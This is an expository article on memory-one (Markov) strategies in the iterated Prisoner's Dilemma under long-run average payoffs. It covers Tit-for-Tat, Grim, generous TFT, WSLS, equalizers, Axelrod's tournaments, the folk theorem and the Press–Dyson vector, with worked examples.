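# Markov strategies that sustain cooperation in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma under long-run average payoffs

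## The repeated game and strategies with one round of memory

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and each sees the other's choice before the next round. In any single round a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Game theorists, biologists and political scientists have long used the repeated game to study how cooperation can last among players who care only about their own payoffs. Some strategies that look back only one round give both players the full payoff of mutual cooperation and leave neither with a reason to change. In 2013 the mathematician Ethan Akin of the City College in New York worked out exactly which ones do when payoffs are measured by their long-run average per round.

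### The single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible applications to nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

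Without the story, four numbers remain. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 the "conventional values", because they occur most often in the literature. With these numbers the game between players X and Y looks like this, with X's payoff first in each cell:

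| | Y cooperates (c) | Y defects (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates (c)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects (d)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S, produces the dilemma. If Y cooperates, X gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Y defects, X gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. X gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Y. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

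A further condition, 2R > T+S, matters only once the game repeats. Two players could take turns defecting, X in odd rounds and Y in even ones, and each would then average (T+S)/2, which is 2.5 here. The condition keeps that average below R. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 a round, and a strategy that kept both players cooperating would earn them less than that. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studies both games that meet the condition and games that don't. It rescales the payoffs so that R=1 and P=0, writes S as u and T as 1+v, and finds that alternating yields more than full cooperation exactly when u+v exceeds 1. The conventional values rescale to u = −1/2 and v = 1, which sum to 1/2, well below that threshold.

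The payoffs measure how desirable each outcome is to a player, counting everything the player cares about. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with a prisoner who betrays a partner, walks free, and then has to face the partner's friends. If the prisoner expects a beating, the outcome "I defect, you cooperate" may be worth less to him than R, in which case the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such outside threats remove the dilemma by changing the payoffs, whereas repetition leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged.

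### Best replies, equilibrium and dominance

A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise in the game. A best reply to an opponent's strategy gives a payoff at least as high against it as any other strategy would. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy is a best reply to every strategy the opponent might use.

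Dominance is a much stronger condition than equilibrium. A dominant strategy is a best reply to anything the other player does, whereas an equilibrium strategy need only be a best reply to the other player's equilibrium strategy. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show the difference with a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same letter, U or D, and 0 if they do not. Both choosing U is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing D, but neither letter is dominant because the best choice depends on the other player. Most games likewise have no dominant strategy, but in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma defection is dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

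### Plans that look back one round

In the repeated game a strategy has to cover the first round and also every possible history after it. Akin splits it accordingly into a first move and a plan, meaning a rule for responding to whatever has happened so far. A Markov plan, or memory-one plan, uses only the outcome of the previous round. Since that round had one of four outcomes, four probabilities describe the plan completely:

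p = (p1, p2, p3, p4) = the probabilities of cooperating after cc, cd, dc and dd.

Each player writes her own move first, so cd means "I cooperated and the other defected". A Markov strategy consists of a plan and a first move, which may be random. A plan is deterministic when all four of its probabilities are 0 or 1, so there are sixteen deterministic plans. Six of them recur throughout the subject.

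| Plan | Vector | What its user does |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | (1,1,1,1) | always cooperates |
| AllD | (0,0,0,0) | always defects |
| TFT (Tit-for-Tat) | (1,0,1,0) | copies the opponent's last move |
| Grim | (1,0,0,0) | cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so one defection ends it for good |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | (1,0,0,1) | repeats the last move after getting T or R, changes it after getting P or S |
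| Repeat | (1,1,0,0) | repeats the last move whatever the opponent did |

All except AllD are what Akin calls agreeable, meaning that p1 = 1, so a player using one always cooperates after mutual cooperation. Softer versions of TFT have the form (1,x,1,x). A player using one always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability x after the opponent defects. The worked example below uses x = 1/4, which gives (1,1/4,1,1/4).

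### From two plans to a Markov chain

Suppose X uses the plan p and Y uses the plan q, each written with its user's own move first. If the last round was cd in X's order, X cooperated and Y defected, so X now cooperates with probability p2. In Y's order the same round was dc, so Y cooperates with probability q3. After a dc round in X's order, X uses p3 and Y uses q2. The outcomes cc and dd are the same in both orders, so Y uses q1 and q4 respectively. Y's probabilities of cooperating, listed in X's order, are therefore (q1, q3, q2, q4). The second and third entries are swapped because, by convention, a plan has the same vector whichever player uses it.

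Given the last outcome, the players choose independently, so the chance of each next outcome is a product of two probabilities. The sixteen products form the transition matrix M:

| From \ to | cc | cd | dc | dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cc** | p1·q1 | p1·(1−q1) | (1−p1)·q1 | (1−p1)·(1−q1) |
| **cd** | p2·q3 | p2·(1−q3) | (1−p2)·q3 | (1−p2)·(1−q3) |
| **dc** | p3·q2 | p3·(1−q2) | (1−p3)·q2 | (1−p3)·(1−q2) |
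| **dd** | p4·q4 | p4·(1−q4) | (1−p4)·q4 | (1−p4)·(1−q4) |

Every row of M sums to 1. The next outcome depends only on the present one, which is the defining property of a Markov chain and the reason for the name "Markov plan". The first moves determine the probabilities of the four outcomes in round one, which form a row vector v(1). Multiplying v(1) by M gives the probabilities for round two, and in general v(n+1) = v(n)·M.

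A distribution v is stationary if vM = v. This means that if the four outcomes have these probabilities in one round, they have them in the next round too. A terminal set is a group of outcomes that play cannot leave once it has entered, and that contains no smaller such group. Each terminal set has exactly one stationary distribution that gives positive probability to all its members and zero to every other outcome. Every other stationary distribution is a mixture of these. Outcomes outside all terminal sets may occur early on, but play eventually leaves them for good.

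### Long-run averages

With a distribution v = (v1, v2, v3, v4) over cc, cd, dc and dd, the players' expected payoffs per round are

s_X = 3·v1 + 0·v2 + 5·v3 + 1·v4 and s_Y = 3·v1 + 5·v2 + 0·v3 + 1·v4.

The long-run payoffs cannot always be read off the limit of v(n), because v(n) does not always converge. Suppose both players use TFT and cooperate until Y defects once by accident. In the next round X copies the defection, while Y copies X's earlier cooperation. They swap moves again in the round after that, and the outcomes alternate between cd and dc forever. The running average still converges. Over many rounds half the outcomes are cd and half are dc, so the average distribution is (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and each player averages 2.5.

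The long-run average payoff is the limit, as n grows, of the mean payoff over the first n rounds, and the limit distribution v is the limit of the averaged outcome probabilities. These limits always exist for two Markov plans. The limit distribution is also stationary. Multiplying the average of the outcome distributions v(1), …, v(n) by the transition matrix M gives the average of v(2), …, v(n+1), because v(k)M = v(k+1). The two averages differ by (v(n+1) − v(1))/n, whose entries are at most 1/n in size. This difference goes to zero as n grows, so vM = v.

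But the stationary distribution need not be unique, and when it isn't, the first moves or an early accident can decide the result. TFT against TFT has three terminal sets, which are {cc}, {dd} and {cd, dc}. Two players who both start by cooperating get 3 each in every round, two who both start by defecting get 1 each, and two who start with different moves average 2.5 each. This is why Press and Dyson say that TFT produces indeterminate scores when both players use it. The table shows what happens under several strategies when both players use the same one and Y defects once after a run of mutual cooperation.

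| Both use | What follows the round cd | Long-run average (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | dc, cd, dc, … | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Grim | dd for ever | 1, 1 |
| WSLS | dd once, then cc for ever | 3, 3 |
| Repeat | cd for ever | 0, 5 |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | cc for ever, after four rounds on average | 3, 3 |

For WSLS against itself, {cc} is the only terminal set, so the average payoff is 3 whatever the first moves are. Repeat against itself has four terminal sets, one for each outcome, so the first outcome repeats forever and determines the average payoffs.

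The terminal set that play reaches can also depend on chance. Suppose X uses (1,1/2,1/2,0), which is halfway between TFT and Repeat, against Y's TFT. Play now leaves the alternation between cd and dc with probability 1/2 each round, moving to cc from cd and to dd from dc. Starting from cd, play ends in permanent cooperation with probability 2/3 and in permanent defection with probability 1/3. The limit distribution is (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3), and each player's expected average is 7/3, although in any single run both average 3 or both average 1.

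None of this arises when every entry of both plans lies strictly between 0 and 1. Any outcome can then follow any other, so all four form a single terminal set and the first moves do not affect the long-run averages. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example with the conventional payoffs. One player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the opponent's cooperation and 0.3 after a defection, the other with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. The stationary distribution is (63, 81, 49, 63)/256, and the averages are 1.94 for the more generous player and 2.57 for the stingier one. By contrast, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), play between two deterministic plans without errors eventually enters a fixed cycle, and the starting point can determine which cycle.

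Early gains do not affect a player's long-run average payoff. A player who exploits the other for a thousand rounds, earning 5 per round instead of 3, gains 2,000 points, but this adds only 2,000/n to the average after n rounds, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Akin acknowledged this caveat in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015), where he described ignoring the transient benefits of early defection as part of the structure of the game he was studying. Early gains do count under the main alternative, discounting, which gives each round less weight than the one before.

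### One chain in full

Let X use (1,1/4,1,1/4) and let Y use AllD, (0,0,0,0). Y never cooperates, so the columns for cc and dc contain only zeros:

| From \ to | cc | cd | dc | dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cc** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cd** | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| **dc** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **dd** | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

After the first round, play never reaches cc or dc and keeps moving between cd and dd, so {cd, dd} is the only terminal set. Stationarity requires v2 = (1/4)·v2 + (1/4)·v4, and since v2 + v4 = 1, this gives v2 = 1/4 and v4 = 3/4. The limit distribution is (0, 1/4, 0, 3/4), whatever X's first move. X averages 0·(1/4) + 1·(3/4) = 0.75, and Y averages 5·(1/4) + 1·(3/4) = 2.

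If X cooperates in round one, Y gets 5 in that round and expects 2 in every round after that. His expected average after n rounds is 2 + 3/n, which is 2.3 after ten rounds and 2.003 after a thousand.

Y has beaten X, 2 to 0.75. Akin points out that in evolutionary models what matters is how a player does compared with competitors, so Y might be content there. In classical game theory, though, Y wants the highest payoff for himself and cares about X's only as a clue to what she will do. By that standard he has done badly, because cooperating every round against the same plan would have brought him 3.

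### Arbitrary opponents and equilibrium in the repeated game

Y need not use a Markov plan. His moves may depend on the whole history or follow a fixed schedule, and then the running averages may fail to converge. Suppose X uses AllC and Y alternates blocks of cooperation and defection, each block ten times as long as the one before. Y has cooperated in about 10/11 of all rounds at the end of a long block of cooperation, and in about 1/11 at the end of a long block of defection. His average payoff therefore keeps swinging between roughly 3.2 and 4.8.

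Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi also note, in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026), that the limit defining long-run payoffs may not exist for general strategies, though it does for any two memory-one strategies. Akin therefore uses limit points of the running averages, which are distributions that the averages come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. At least one always exists because the averages are bounded. Akin calls every such point a limit distribution, and his claims about a plan cover all of them, so an opponent cannot escape a result by keeping the averages from converging.

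The earlier definitions carry over to the repeated game, so a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can raise his or her own long-run average by switching to any other strategy, including ones with a longer memory. There are uncountably many alternatives, but only finitely many need checking, because Lesigang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some deterministic Markov strategy is always a best reply to any Markov strategy. Against (1,1/4,1,1/4), for example, AllD earns 2. If Y instead alternates between cooperation and defection, he gets 5 in each round where he defects and 3/4 on average in each round where he cooperates. His long-run average is then 2.875, which is better than AllD but less than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation.

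AllD against AllD remains a Nash equilibrium however long the game lasts, because nobody can average more than 1 against an opponent who always defects. But AllD is no longer dominant. Against a Grim player who cooperates in the first round, AllD averages 1, while a player who always cooperates averages 3.

### How much the two players can get together

Adding the two payoff formulas gives

s_X + s_Y = 6·v1 + 5·(v2+v3) + 2·v4,

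or in general 2R·v1 + (T+S)·(v2+v3) + 2P·v4. The largest coefficient is 2R, because 2R > T+S and R > P. The sum can therefore never exceed 6, and since the four shares add up to 1, it falls short of 6 by exactly (v2+v3) + 4·v4. It reaches 6 only when v2, v3 and v4 are all zero, which leaves v1 = 1 and 3 for each player. Akin states this as an equivalence: the two averages sum to 2R if and only if the limit distribution is (1,0,0,0), and if and only if both players average R. The alternating TFT players, with 5 between them, lose a point by it, and X and Y in the worked example, with 2.75, lose more than half of what was available.

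The limit distribution can be (1,0,0,0) even if a player defects infinitely often. If Y defects in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and X keeps cooperating, the share of those rounds tends to zero and both players' long-run average payoffs are exactly 3. The equivalence requires only that the share of rounds with any defection tend to zero.

Subtracting the formulas gives s_Y − s_X = 5·(v2 − v3), so the players do equally well exactly when each is exploited as often as the other. Together, the two relations imply that Y can average more than 3 only if X averages less than 3, and that if X averages at least 3, Y can match her only if both cooperate in almost every round.

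## Cooperation in repeated games before 2012

By the 1950s game theorists knew that repeating a game can create equilibria that a single round lacks. They called this result the folk theorem because it could not be credited to any one person. According to Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, Robert Aumann gave the first formal definition of the infinitely repeated game in 1959, specifying the strategies and the payoffs they produce. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics, largely for his work on repeated games.

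### The folk theorem

By the folk theorem for long-run averages, the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are exactly the pairs of average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as he can guarantee himself whatever his opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is P, because a player who always defects gets at least P in every round, and an opponent who always defects can keep him from averaging more.

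With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the equilibrium payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓), which covers two thirds of the area of all feasible payoffs. Permanent mutual defection gives the corner (1, 1), and mutual cooperation gives (3, 3).

In the proof, both players follow a fixed schedule of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects in every later round. Suppose Y cooperates in every round while X alternates between cooperating and defecting, so that play runs cc, dc, cc, dc and so on. X averages (3+5)/2 = 4 and Y averages (3+0)/2 = 1.5. A player who departs may gain a few points in that round but can get at most 1 in each later round, so his long-run average is at most 1. This is less than either player gets from the schedule, so neither gains by departing. The same argument works for any schedule that gives both players an average of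 at least 1. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than 1, since he could switch to AllD and get at least that much.

A strategy that punishes departures in this way is a trigger strategy. In many games, carrying out the threat also hurts the punisher. Aumann (2005), in *War and Peace*, illustrates this with a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena can split evenly, giving each of them 10, or greedily, taking 100 and leaving Colin 1. Colin can wipe out both payoffs. His threat to do so forever keeps Rowena from being greedy, but if she is greedy anyway, he loses 1 in every round by carrying it out. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion of perfect equilibrium requires threats to be worth carrying out. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1976 that the folk theorem still holds under this requirement, and Ariel Rubinstein proved a similar result independently. In their proofs, players punish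 a departure only until the gain from it is gone, and anyone who fails to punish is punished next.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to defect forever loses nothing by defecting too. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the threat of playing a single-round equilibrium forever in games where players discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, present his result as showing that players can sustain any outcome they both prefer to an equilibrium of the single round, provided they discount the future little enough.

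Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, compares infinite payoff streams using a criterion under which a player prefers one stream to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. A single extra gain of 2 points therefore matters under this criterion, but it vanishes from a long-run average. Fudenberg and Maskin note that long-run averages support more equilibria, because players strictly gain from deviating only if it raises their payoff in infinitely many rounds.

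All of these results need a game without a known last round. If both players know that the game ends after round 200, defection in that round can't be punished later, so both defect. Play in round 199 then can't affect round 200, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin call this the classic example of how much smaller the set of equilibria can be when the horizon is fixed.

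### What Grim proves

For the schedule "always cooperate", the trigger strategy is Grim, which needs only one round of memory, so *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* says that the proof of the folk theorem gives an explicit memory-one example.

Suppose X uses Grim and cooperates in round one. If Y never defects, both players get 3 in every round. If Y defects once, X defects in every later round and Y's long-run average is at most 1. If Y randomizes, his expected average is a weighted average of these two cases. For example, if he has a one-in-ten chance of ever defecting, it is at most 0.9·3 + 0.1·1 = 2.8.

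A player using Grim needs to remember only one round to hold every opponent, however long the opponent's memory, to a long-run average payoff of at most 3. If an opponent averages 3, so does the Grim player. Both results assume that players never make mistakes.

Some schedules in the folk theorem require more than one round of memory. In the unequal schedule above, X may defect every other round. If he defects twice in a row, the second defection produces the same outcome, dc, as a permitted one, so Y must remember two rounds to notice the violation. The folk theorem covers strategies in general, so it gives little guidance about strategies with one round of memory.

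The folk theorem also does not single out cooperation. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as typically almost unrestricted when players care enough about the future. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that perfect equilibrium rules out virtually nothing that an observer might see over a finite stretch of play. Under long-run averages, for example, players can follow any fixed sequence of moves for ten rounds and still be in equilibrium if they cooperate from round eleven on and punish any departure from this plan with permanent defection. The first ten rounds have no effect on the averages. Sorin describes the limitation as a difference between enabling cooperation and enforcing it. In 1989 he and Aumann proved a result of the second kind, but only for games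 of common interest and players with limited recall.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out to learn which strategies do well against the strategies other people choose. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Each side scored 600 points in a match if both always cooperated, and 200 if both always defected.

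TFT, submitted by the psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; the first author is a different Rapoport) reproduces the whole table of scores. Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi's program came second with 500, and Grim, under the name Friedman, came seventh with 473. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that do not defect first, although some made an exception for the last rounds. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 600 against TFT's 595, the scores that result when one side defects in rounds 199 and 200 of an otherwise cooperative match. It could time its defections this way because everyone knew when the match would end.

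Axelrod noticed that two low-ranking programs, which he called kingmakers, largely decided the order among the nice ones. For example, TFT scored 597 against each of the two, whereas Grim scored 307 and 207. Those two matches put Grim 680 points behind TFT, or 45 points per match when averaged over all its matches, more than the 31 points that separated them in the final table. Grim did better against the random program, scoring 598 to TFT's 441.

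Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that all 62 entrants could study the earlier results. To prevent last-round defections, Axelrod drew the match lengths at random, based on a 0.346% chance of ending after each move. TFT won again. In his 1984 book, Axelrod attributed its success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

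Rapoport and colleagues later tested how much TFT's success depended on the tournament's set-up. They took the scores from the 1979 tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the winner of each group going on to a final round. TFT won 11% of these contests, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. When they ranked programs by the number of matches won, TFT came last, since a TFT player can never outscore an opponent. This ranking is weaker evidence against TFT than it looks, because a player who wants many points in a Prisoner's Dilemma has no reason to care who scored more in a given match, unlike in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

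The programs from the first tournament no longer exist. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code for the second one running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. They used the four match lengths Axelrod reported (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds) and worked out the missing fifth, 156, from his stated average of 151. TFT won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won about 31%. It plays much like TFT but can break out of a run of mutual or alternating defections. Since Axelrod ran the tournament only once, a different random seed could have made Borufsen's entry the winner. The 1980 runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to twelfth place after the team fixed a variable that the program did not reset between matches.

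Knight and colleagues also added strategies from a modern library of 209 to the field. TFT remained the most frequent winner when they added up to four. When they added all 209, making 272 strategies, a lookup table trained by an evolutionary algorithm came first, and the best of Axelrod's original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Borufsen's program also finished ahead of TFT in the original field when each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong. As Knight and colleagues point out, however, the entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

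Unlike a tournament score, which depends on who else enters, equilibrium depends on whether any opponent can average more than 3 against the strategy. No opponent can do so against TFT. If X plays TFT and starts by cooperating, X defects exactly once for each of Y's defections, one round later. The number of rounds in which Y exploits X therefore exceeds the number in which X exploits Y by at most one. In the long run the two shares are equal, so the players' averages are equal. Since these can't sum to more than 6, neither can exceed 3, and if Y averages 3, so does X. This argument relies on TFT copying the opponent's last move exactly, so it does not carry over to strategies with other cooperation probabilities.

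### Generous Tit-for-Tat

TFT is vulnerable to mistakes. A single mistake sets two TFT players alternating between cd and dc, and another can move them into sustained mutual defection or back to cooperation. If each move has the same chance of going wrong, however small, the four outcomes become equally common over time, and each player averages (3+0+5+1)/4 = 2.25 per round.

In a 1985 paper on the best level of generosity in an uncertain environment, Per Molander proposed a remedy for mistakes. A player should overlook a defection with probability x, which corresponds to a strategy of the form (1,x,1,x). A higher x repairs mistakes faster but makes defection more profitable, so x needs an upper limit.

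The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the limit on x, the probability that X cooperates after Y defects, as the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). Each value corresponds to a way of exploiting a generous player. If Y defects once and then returns to cooperating, he gains T−R = 2 points in that round. X then defects in the next round with probability 1−x, in which case Y loses R−S = 3 points. Y does not benefit as long as 3(1−x) is at least 2, so x can be at most 1/3. If Y instead defects in every round, he averages 5x + 1·(1−x) = 1+4x, which is at most 3 when x is at most 1/2. The table gives Y's average for several values of x.

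| x | Y always defects | Y defects every other round | Y always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.875 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |

The smaller bound, 1/3, is binding, and generous TFT usually means the plan (1,1/3,1,1/3). If two players using this plan start alternating between cooperation and defection after a mistake, they take three rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation.

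Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund also arrived at generous TFT in 1992, by simulating evolution. They started with a population of many strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected, and let the more successful ones multiply. Strategies close to AllD did best at first. Then a small group close to TFT took over, and finally generous TFT, which cooperated after about a third of defections, replaced it. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that TFT made cooperation possible but was not the end point of evolution.

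The payoffs explain why TFT spreads among defectors first and generous TFT takes over later. A TFT player averages 1 against AllD, the same as the defector, and 3 against another TFT player, so a small group of TFT players does better than the surrounding defectors. A generous TFT player averages only 2/3 against AllD, while the defector gets 7/3, so generous players in a population of defectors do better only when they make up more than a third of it. Once TFT has driven out the defectors, rare errors reduce the average payoff between TFT players to 2.25, whereas a generous player averages nearly 3 against both TFT and other generous players.

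### Win-stay, lose-shift

In 1989, David and Vivian Kraines studied a different way of reacting to the last round, which they called Pavlov. The player raises or lowers the probability of cooperating in steps of 1/n, depending on the last payoff. WSLS, the plan (1,0,0,1), is the case n = 1. Nowak and Sigmund made WSLS widely known in 1993, when they repeated their simulations with all four probabilities free to vary. The strategies that took over most often were close to WSLS.

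One advantage of WSLS is that two players using it recover from a mistake after a single round of mutual defection. Another is that WSLS exploits unconditional cooperators. If a WSLS player accidentally defects against AllC, she gets 5, which counts as a win, so she keeps defecting. A generous TFT player goes back to cooperating after such a mistake, so unconditional cooperators can spread among generous TFT players, and defectors can then invade by exploiting them.

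Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) does badly against a player who always defects (AllD). The WSLS player alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1, averaging 0.5. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3. He would get the same average by cooperating, because the conventional payoffs satisfy T+P = 2R. If T were 5.1, he would do better by defecting. WSLS is therefore a borderline case at these payoffs, and simulations are a poor way to settle it.

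### Fixing the opponent's payoff

"Equal Pay for All Prisoners", a short 1997 article by Maarten Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, presented Markov strategies that give every opponent the same long-run average payoff, however the opponent plays. These strategies are now called equalizers. A player can use one to fix the opponent's average at any value from P to R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the plan (3/4,1/4,1/2,1/4) fixes it at 2 under the conventional payoffs.

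For example, if each cooperative move by X is worth 4 points to Y, we can add Y's payoff in a round to 4 times the probability that X will cooperate in the next round.

| Outcome (X's move first) | Y's payoff | Chance that X cooperates next | Payoff + 4 × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 3 | 3/4 | 6 |
| cd | 5 | 1/4 | 6 |
| dc | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| dd | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |

Y's payoff in a round plus 4 times the chance that X cooperates in the next round equals 6 if X cooperates now and 2 if she defects, regardless of Y's move. If Y defects, he loses any points he gains now, in expectation, because X is less likely to cooperate later. Y's payoff in each round is therefore 2, plus 4 if X cooperates now, minus 4 times the chance that she cooperates next. Over many rounds, the last two terms cancel between neighbouring rounds in expectation. Y's expected total after n rounds is within 4 points of 2n,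 so his average tends to 2.

X's own average payoff still depends on what Y does. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3.67, and if Y always defects, X gets 0.75, while Y gets 2 in both cases. If both players use this plan, they are in equilibrium because neither can change their own payoff, but neither gains by staying with it.

### What was missing

Several Markov strategies that could sustain cooperation were known by the end of the 1990s, along with arguments for each. The argument for Grim relied on permanent punishment, the one for TFT on counting exploited rounds, and the one for generous TFT on weighing a gain against a later loss. Much of the case for WSLS came from simulations. In 1980 the mathematician Steve Smale had proposed strategies that respond to the average of all past payoffs, an idea that later work on longer memory took up. None of these arguments gave a general test of whether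 a strategy with four arbitrary probabilities sustains cooperation.

The plans (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) and (1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4) differ in a single entry. If Y defects after every round of mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise, he averages 2.95 against the first plan and 3.05 against the second. The second plan therefore fails to support cooperation as an equilibrium, since Y earns more than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation. The first plan might fail too, because some other reply might earn more than 3, and before 2012 there was no simple condition on the four numbers that would rule this out. Akin recalls that researchers had done so much work on this Markov model that the ideas Press and Dyson published that year surprised people.

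## The payoff relations found in 2012

William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, started from a question close to the one Akin later answered. He wanted to know whether two players who look back only one round can have strategies such that each would lose by changing his own. He wrote a program to search for them, but it kept crashing, each time at a different point, and all the points lay on a plane. He had assumed in the program that a player's strategy affects his own payoff, and at those points it did not. The crashes came from equalizers, which Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described in 1997. Press showed his result to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who a day later sent back general equations that cover equalizers and a much larger family of strategies. Press tells the story in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any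 Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge.

### The Press–Dyson vector

Take X's Markov plan p and subtract 1 from its first two entries:

p̃ = p − (1,1,0,0) = (p1−1, p2−1, p3, p4).

Akin named the vector p̃ = p − (1,1,0,0) the Press–Dyson vector, where p lists X's probabilities of cooperating after cc, cd, dc and dd. The subtracted vector is 1 where X has just cooperated and 0 where she has just defected, so each entry of p̃ is the change in her probability of cooperating from one round to the next. The first two entries can't be positive because X has just cooperated, and the last two can't be negative because she has just defected.

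The product of this vector with every limit distribution is zero:

v1·(p1−1) + v2·(p2−1) + v3·p3 + v4·p4 = 0.

In the long run, X switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back. Her plan alone therefore restricts how often each outcome can occur. The table gives the restriction for several plans.

| X's plan | Press–Dyson vector | Restriction on the long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
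| TFT | (0,−1,1,0) | v2 = v3 |
| Grim | (0,−1,0,0) | v2 = 0 |
| WSLS | (0,−1,0,1) | v2 = v4 |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | (0,−3/4,1,1/4) | (3/4)·v2 = v3 + (1/4)·v4 |
| Repeat | (0,0,0,0) | none |

For TFT, the relation reduces to the earlier count of exploited rounds, so both players have the same average payoff. Against AllD, the plan (1,1/4,1,1/4) produced the shares (0, 1/4, 0, 3/4), which satisfy the relation because 3/4 of 1/4 equals 1/4 of 3/4. Repeat is the only plan for which the relation places no restriction on the shares.

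### Why the product is zero

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a proof that needs only addition and subtraction. Here a(n) is the probability that X cooperates in round n, and v(n) lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in that round.

1. X cooperates in round n exactly when the outcome is cc or cd, so a(n) = v1(n) + v2(n).
2. Her next move depends only on that outcome, so a(n+1) = p1·v1(n) + p2·v2(n) + p3·v3(n) + p4·v4(n).
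3. Subtracting one line from the other gives a(n+1) − a(n) = p̃·v(n), the product of the Press–Dyson vector with v(n).
4. Add these equations for rounds 1 to n. On the left every term except the last and the first cancels, which leaves a(n+1) − a(1).
5. Both of these are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by n shows that the average of p̃·v(k) over the first n rounds is within 1/n of zero.

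As n grows, the average goes to zero, and so does the product of p̃ with any limit distribution.

The proof works however Y chooses his moves, even if he remembers the whole game, follows a fixed schedule or changes his plan every round. It also works if his play keeps the running averages from converging, because the 1/n bound applies to each of them and so to every limit point. The proof does require X to use the same plan p throughout.

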